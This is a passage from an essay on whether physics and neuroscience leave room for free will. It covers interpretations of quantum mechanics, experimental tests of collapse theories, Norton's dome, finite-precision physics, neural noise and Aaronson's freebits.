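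Peter Tse, another neuroscientist, gives memory a more immediate role in *The Neural Basis of Free Will* (2013). A neuron fires when its inputs meet certain criteria, which depend partly on the strengths of its connections. Tse argues that brain activity can rapidly change those strengths and so reset the criteria. The neuron then fires if its next inputs, which vary by chance, meet the new criteria. A decision can thus affect what happens later without having to cause itself.

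Suppose Lena is planning dinner for a vegetarian friend. She knows 64 dishes and wants one with no meat that takes less than an hour. Four qualify, and chance settles which comes to mind first. Her criteria supply the four bits of information needed to narrow 64 dishes to four, and chance supplies the two bits needed to pick one of those. The meal is therefore neither fixed in advance nor a mere accident, and she can explain why it has no meat.

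Lena can't explain in the same way why she is serving risotto and not curry. That choice is still a random draw, as in Briegel and Müller's model. Tse could answer that she can leave less to chance by adding a criterion, such as a dish her friend hasn't eaten before. But the more her criteria settle, the less the indeterminism contributes. A critic can also ask what settled the criteria. If it was Lena's concern for her friend, that concern has causes too, and a deterministic machine could reset its criteria in the same way. Tse's mechanism shows how one moment's thinking can govern the next, whether or not the future is determined.

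## Whether physics leaves the future open, and whether brains are affected

Tse's mechanism would work in a deterministic brain too, but libertarians need brains with more than one possible future. Quantum mechanics can meet this need only if its outcomes are really undetermined and affect what neurons do.

### Four accounts of one result

Suppose a silver atom passes through a magnet that sends it up or down, with amplitudes of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. The Born rule gives the atom a 36% probability of going up, and it goes up. Physicists agree on the probability but disagree about what happened.

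The Schrödinger equation, which governs how wave functions change, would by itself leave the atom, the detector and anyone reading it in a combination of both results. Collapse theories add random jumps that remove all but one result, and nothing beforehand determines which one remains. In the version that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each proton or neutron jumps about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years, so a lone atom almost never collapses. A one-gram detector contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so about 60 million of them jump every second, and one jump is enough to leave only one result.

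Bohm's deterministic theory has no jumps, because the atom's exact starting position determines the result. In a simple model of this experiment, the possible paths never cross, so atoms that start in the top 36% of the beam go up and the rest go down. Nobody can find out beforehand where in the beam an atom is without disturbing its wave function.

According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur. The world divides into branches, with a physicist who sees "up" in one and a physicist who sees "down" in another. The Schrödinger equation determines all the branches together. Critics ask what a 36% probability could mean if both results are certain to happen, and physicists still dispute the answers.

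Christopher Fuchs and other defenders of QBism treat the 36% as the expectation of whoever is about to look, not as an objective probability. They think the Born rule helps an agent keep her expectations consistent with one another and does not describe a tendency in the atom. Fuchs thinks the result is something new that nothing had fixed, but the rule would be just as useful to an agent in a deterministic world.

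Collapse theories, Bohm's theory and many worlds predict almost the same observations. Bohm's law of motion preserves the Born probabilities, so particles that start out distributed according to them remain so. In many worlds, air molecules and light quickly carry away traces of each result, and the branches then stop noticeably affecting one another. A physicist in one branch therefore sees what she would have seen after a collapse. The predictions of collapse theories differ only because their jumps should disrupt the quantum behaviour of large objects and shake particles slightly.

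The interpretations of quantum mechanics differ more in what they offer an incompatibilist. If a quantum event settles whether Alice lies, a collapse theory leaves both lying and telling the truth open. Bohm's theory does not, because the particles' positions already fix what she will do. In the many-worlds interpretation, one later Alice lies and another tells the truth, and neither could have changed the set of branches.

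### The search for collapse

Physicists can look for collapse by putting ever larger objects into two places at once. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino 2025) reports interference with sodium particles of more than 7,000 atoms, each spread over more than ten times its own diameter. Each particle weighs about as much as 170,000 protons. In the 1986 theory, such a particle would collapse only about once in 1,900 years, so the experiment mainly tests theories in which collapse is much faster.

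A more sensitive method is to look for the faint X-rays that charged particles should emit if collapse constantly jostles them. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for these X-rays with a dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon. They found no significant excess.

Their main target was a later theory in which collapse is continuous. Its radiation depends on the collapse rate λ and on the distance r beyond which collapse separates alternatives:

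radiation ∝ λ/r²

With the original values of λ = 10⁻¹⁶ per second and r = 10⁻⁷ metres, λ/r² is 0.01 in standard units. The experiment's upper limit is 0.0037, at 95% confidence. The experiment is the first to exclude the original values, but doubling r would lower the ratio to 0.0025, which the limit still allows.

Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently proposed that gravity causes collapse, and that collapse is faster the more the alternatives differ in where their mass is. The calculation has to treat each particle's mass as slightly smeared out, and less smearing means faster collapse and stronger radiation. A natural choice for the smearing is the distance over which a nucleus in a crystal is spread, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in germanium. In 2021, physicists in the same laboratory reported 576 events in a germanium detector, where they expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. By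 their formula, smearing of the natural size would have added about 144,000 events. The xenon experiment has since raised the minimum allowed smearing to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 90 times the natural value.

Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, caution against overinterpreting the experiment's result. The predicted radiation follows from Diósi's equations for the random jostling, but Penrose estimated only how long a superposition lasts, and that estimate alone does not predict radiation. Jostling that is weaker at high frequencies would produce fewer X-rays.

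*Wavefunction Collapse in String Theory* (2026) argues that the smearing still allowed tends to make collapse too slow to explain why large objects have definite positions. This conclusion depends on the size of the smallest object that has to collapse. According to Aprile and colleagues, with smearing of up to roughly 10⁻⁷ metres, an object 10 micrometres across would still collapse within a hundredth of a second, about the shortest time the eye can notice.

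Finding the radiation would be strong evidence against Bohm's theory and many worlds as they stand. It would not quite prove indeterminism, because a hidden deterministic process might produce the jostling, as a pseudo-random generator produces random-looking digits.

### Newton's laws without a unique future

Newton's laws allow a ball at rest on top of Norton's dome to stay there or slide off at any moment, although physicists often treat Newtonian mechanics as the model of a deterministic theory. A ball rolled up an ordinary rounded hill with exactly enough speed to reach the top slows down so much that it never quite arrives. On the dome, it arrives after a finite time and stops. Newton's laws allow every motion to happen in reverse, so they also allow a ball at rest on top to leave. Nothing in the resting ball's state shows when it arrived or fixes when it will leave.

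Norton (2008) answers several objections in *The Dome*. A critic might add a fourth law to Newton's to restore determinism, but a law that only required determinism would not settle whether the ball stays or when it leaves. Others call the dome unphysical. Norton agrees that nobody could build one, since quantum mechanics prevents a ball from being exactly at rest at an exact point. But the example concerns what Newton's theory implies, and that theory is false anyway.

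In *Indeterministic Physical Systems* (2016), Norton describes a row of infinitely many dominoes, each thinner and closer to its neighbour than the last. They take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on to fall, so the whole row can topple within a second. Each domino falls because the next one along has hit it, and no domino falls first. A row of a billion dominoes cannot topple itself in this way, and a brain with 86 billion neurons cannot start its own activity in this way either.

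*Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences* (López-Corredoira, 2016) holds that nobody can refute determinism within classical physics without refuting classical physics itself. The dome is a good counterexample. But the paper also says that indeterminism does not imply free will, and the dome supports that claim, since nobody would say the ball decides to move.

### Digits that do not exist yet

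Norton's argument depends on the ball being in an exact state. Del Santo and Gisin (2019), in *Physics without Determinism*, deny that physical systems ever have exact states. If they are right, the future is open even where Newton's equations have only one solution. In the baker's transformation, for example, each binary digit of the starting position fixes one result. If only the first 20 digits exist at the start, the 21st result is not yet determined.

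Del Santo and Gisin replace exact numbers with "finite information quantities". Each digit has a propensity q, its tendency to become 1, and carries this much information:

1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

A settled digit has a propensity of 0 or 1 and carries one bit of information. A digit with a propensity of 0.7 carries about 0.12 bits, and one with a propensity of one half carries none. A position with four settled digits, followed by one at 0.7 and then only digits at one half, contains about 4.12 bits, while a typical exact position would contain infinitely many.

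Their main argument is that a finite volume can hold only a finite amount of information. Physicists have reasons to believe in such a limit, the Bekenstein bound, but it restricts how much information anyone could store and read out. A photon can be polarised at any angle, and an exact angle may have endless digits, yet measuring the photon gives at most one bit. So a limit on readable information does not show that the angle has only finitely many digits.

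Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Del Santo and Gisin confuse a quantity with the number that represents it. A pencil may be √2 units long on one ruler and exactly 1 unit long on another, so the endless digits are not a property of the pencil. This is a fair point about numerals, but changing the ruler does not change the ratio between two pencils' lengths. Kwok leaves open whether an exact physical state would itself contain infinite information.

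Separate propensities for each binary digit also cannot express links between digits. If a position lies somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51, its first binary digit may be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the next five must all be 1, and if it is 1, the next five must all be 0. In their *Reply to a "Comment on 'Physics without determinism'"* (2020), Del Santo and Gisin revise the definition to deal with problems about independent digits, and acknowledge that fundamental questions remain. They also have no settled account of when a digit becomes definite, which may happen as time passes or when something larger, such as a measuring device, requires a value.

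No experiment could decide between the two theories. In *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2020), van der Lugt points out that measuring a digit makes it physically relevant, and both theories agree that it then has a value. In *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020), Gisin likewise says that new random digits have the same practical effect as hidden digits in the usual theory.

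In *The mathematics of free will*, the mathematician Peter Doyle (1997) describes a computer program in which a particle bounces around a triangle on a screen. Everything the particle does is consistent with an exact position and direction that determine its whole future. But the program stores its position and direction only as precisely as the screen requires, so anyone can press one button to give it an orderly future, or another to give it an erratic one, without it ever visibly departing from its straight path.

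The philosopher Charlotte Werndl showed in 2009 how general this problem is. If a deterministic system's starting state has a probability distribution, observations of the system made with limited precision form a random process. Conversely, for any random process there is a deterministic system that gives the same observations. In one such system, the state is the complete list of past and future results, and the law moves along the list one place at a time.

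That construction is easy to make, because the list already contains everything it has to explain. Werndl has also argued that a deterministic model can be preferable when a well-tested theory supports it. The success of Newton's laws in predicting the paths of planets and cannonballs is a reason to use them for a billiard ball, whereas a random model made for one table has no such support. But Del Santo and Gisin's theory keeps Newton's equations, so this argument does not count against it. They accept that deterministic and indeterministic theories each fit the results of both classical and quantum physics, so finite precision is their proposal rather than a discovery of physics.

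### Pervasive indefiniteness

Potter and colleagues make much stronger claims. They argue that determinism is false at every scale, and that philosophers of free will should stop giving it so much attention.

They begin with universal determinism, which requires the world to have an exact state. They say the uncertainty principle rules out such a state, because the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum. In their view this is a fact about the particle, not a limit on measurement. They cite the energy that remains in matter at absolute zero as evidence that particles cannot be perfectly still in an exact place.

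Bohm's theory is a counterexample. In its simplest version, the electron in an undisturbed hydrogen atom can stand still at an exact point. The theory still gives the atom the right energy, because the energy depends on the wave function. It also predicts the usual spread of momentum measurements, because the measurement sets the electron moving. Many worlds survives because it takes the wave function to be the complete state, and a wave function can be exact without giving a particle both an exact position and an exact momentum.

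Potter and colleagues dismiss both theories quickly. They say that Bell's theorem seems to exclude hidden variables, but it does not exclude Bohm's theory. They object that many worlds does not explain why people see only one outcome. Its defenders can answer that each observer is in only one branch, although they still have to explain the probabilities.

They also argue that the universe just after the Big Bang was too small to contain a description of every later event, and that its expansion keeps creating new possible arrangements of matter. The first claim relies on the same limit on information as Del Santo and Gisin's argument. The second does not exclude determinism, because a program that keeps adding memory has ever more possible states but still follows a single path through them.

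Some philosophers accept quantum chance but think that it disappears in objects as large as neurons. Potter and colleagues call the defences of this view "Las Vegas arguments", since what happens in the quantum realm is supposed to stay there. They reply to three:

- **Classical physics has proved determinism.** Following van Strien, they answer that physicists expected determinism and used it as a working assumption, but never established it.
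- **Contact with the surroundings removes quantum effects.** This process, decoherence, explains why nobody sees a cat that is both alive and dead. It does not explain why the cat is alive and not dead, so the result may still be a matter of chance.
- **Small random events average out.** They do in a planet's orbit over a few centuries, but not in chaotic systems, which magnify small differences.

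These replies are good, and the last gives the best reason to think that large-scale events are undetermined. A difference the width of an atom grows to almost a metre after 33 doublings. Potter and colleagues cite simulations of three black holes in which differences smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, eventually changed the outcome. They treat the Planck length as the smallest possible length, which many physicists suspect but no experiment has shown, though the argument doesn't depend on this. If collapse is a matter of chance, chaos will amplify some of the chance differences until they affect the weather, and probably brains. But if Bohm is right, chaos will amplify differences that the particles' positions had already fixed.

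They also reject "determinism-plus-randomness", their name for the idea that the brain is deterministic except for an occasional quantum accident, and propose "pervasive indefiniteness" instead. In their view, every physical state is slightly vague, interactions constantly make parts of it definite, and chaos spreads the effects, so the future is less definite the further ahead one looks. This requires no special amplifier, and most small events have no identifiable effect of their own.

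Müller, Rumberg and Wagner (2018), in *An introduction to real possibilities, indeterminism, and free will*, distinguish an indeterministic world from an open situation, which itself has more than one possible continuation. If Potter and colleagues are right, practically every situation involving a brain is open.

They have good reasons to reject the idea that a single chance event takes over a deterministic brain. But they also say that interactions resolve the vagueness "apparently genuinely at random", so they have replaced a few large chance events with a vast number of small ones. They still have to explain control by how the brain is organised, as their answer to the luck objection also assumes.

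### Noise in the brain

Much of the brain's noise comes from ion channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms into and out of neurons. Heat makes each channel open and close irregularly. If each has a 10% chance of being open, a patch with 10,000 channels will usually have 1,000 open, give or take 30, a variation of 3%. In a patch with 100 channels, usually ten will be open, give or take three, a variation of 30%. In 2005, Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated that nerve fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire by accident too often to be useful.

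Deterministic collisions between molecules would also produce noise in ion channels, so the noise alone is not evidence of indeterminism. But a large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, according to Potter and colleagues, and collisions magnify small differences very quickly. So if quantum events are undetermined, the noise very probably is too.

In 2010, Michael London and colleagues recorded from the part of the rat cortex that responds to the whiskers and estimated that one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends, causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it reaches. If each of those had the same effect, the third round would produce about 22,000. Inhibition keeps total activity from growing like this, but two brains that differed by one spike would probably soon fire in different detailed patterns.

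They would not necessarily make different decisions. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because the exact timing of spikes is too noisy. The average firing of many neurons is much steadier than the firing of one. If 1,000 neurons each fire ten times, give or take three, and their fluctuations are independent, their average will be ten, give or take 0.1. A difference that small would hardly change a decision unless the options were almost tied, as they are for Kane's businesswoman. Fluctuations that neurons share would matter more, because they do not average out.

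Potter and colleagues find little evidence that single quantum events can generally sway a neuron, and none that mammals' decisions are generally sensitive to one neuron's spike. In one special case, reported by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in 2008, rats trained to respond to stimulation of their cortex could sometimes detect activity in a single neuron, but the effect was weak, and the neuron fired a series of spikes rather than just one. A quantum event outside the brain can also settle a choice, if someone decides to drink tea whenever a Geiger counter clicks. Nobody has shown that a quantum event inside the brain settles an ordinary decision.

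### Unpredictability without known odds

Even if quantum noise does affect decisions, the Born rule gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that unpredictability with known probabilities is the wrong kind for freedom. Nobody can predict when a radium atom will decay, for example, but the probability that it will decay in a given period is known. Aaronson wants choices for which nobody could reliably calculate even the probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk.

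Norton's dome has several possible futures with no probabilities assigned to them, but nobody can build such a dome. In *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will*, Stapp (2008) argues that an experimenter's choice of what to measure is similarly open, because no known law governs it, "statistical or otherwise". In Stapp's view, agents make such choices about their own brains. But collapse theories, Bohm's theory and many worlds all describe measurement without giving minds a special role, so this gap in the laws exists only on one reading of quantum mechanics.

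Aaronson instead suggests that some quantum states have survived since the Big Bang without anything recording what they are. He calls them "freebits", and supposes that some might reach a brain, perhaps carried by ancient light, and affect its ion channels. When a state is unknown, even the probabilities of its outcomes can be unknown. For example, someone who does not know the angle at which a photon is polarised cannot work out its chance of leaving a beam splitter by the vertical output. Measuring the photon would change its state without revealing the angle, and nobody can copy an unknown state to measure the copies.

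Aaronson argues that no known process prepared these states, so nothing justifies any assumption about how likely each angle is. That includes the assumption that all angles are equally likely, which would give odds of one half. The Born rule still holds on his account, but nobody knows which state to apply it to. Freebits therefore have no known odds to violate, unlike the choices of Schrödinger's smoker.

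The proposal could fail a test. Suppose a scanner could give odds for each of Alice's next 10,000 decisions without damaging her brain. If she told the truth about 70% of the time when the scanner gave a 70% chance of truth, and its other odds were as accurate, Aaronson would regard her as no freer in his sense than a radium atom. The odds would have to reflect the state of her brain at the time, because someone who knew only that Alice is honest 70% of the time could also be right on average without learning anything about a particular decision.

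Finding a freebit would be much harder than ruling one out. A failure to predict Alice might only mean that the scanner was poor. Researchers would have to show that a particular quantum state changed what she did, then trace that state back to the early universe without finding any event that had recorded it. No known method could do this with 10¹⁴ collisions a second around each large molecule in her brain.

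A freebit would not require indeterminism, because the early universe might have fixed its effect on Alice. Aaronson suggests that we could then say her choice settles what the early state was, since no record exists to contradict it. This would be a way out of van Inwagen's consequence argument, which assumes that nobody has any choice about the remote past. But a state left over from the Big Bang has no connection with Alice's reasons for lying or telling the truth. Although it could make her harder to predict, it would guide her no better than a coin toss.
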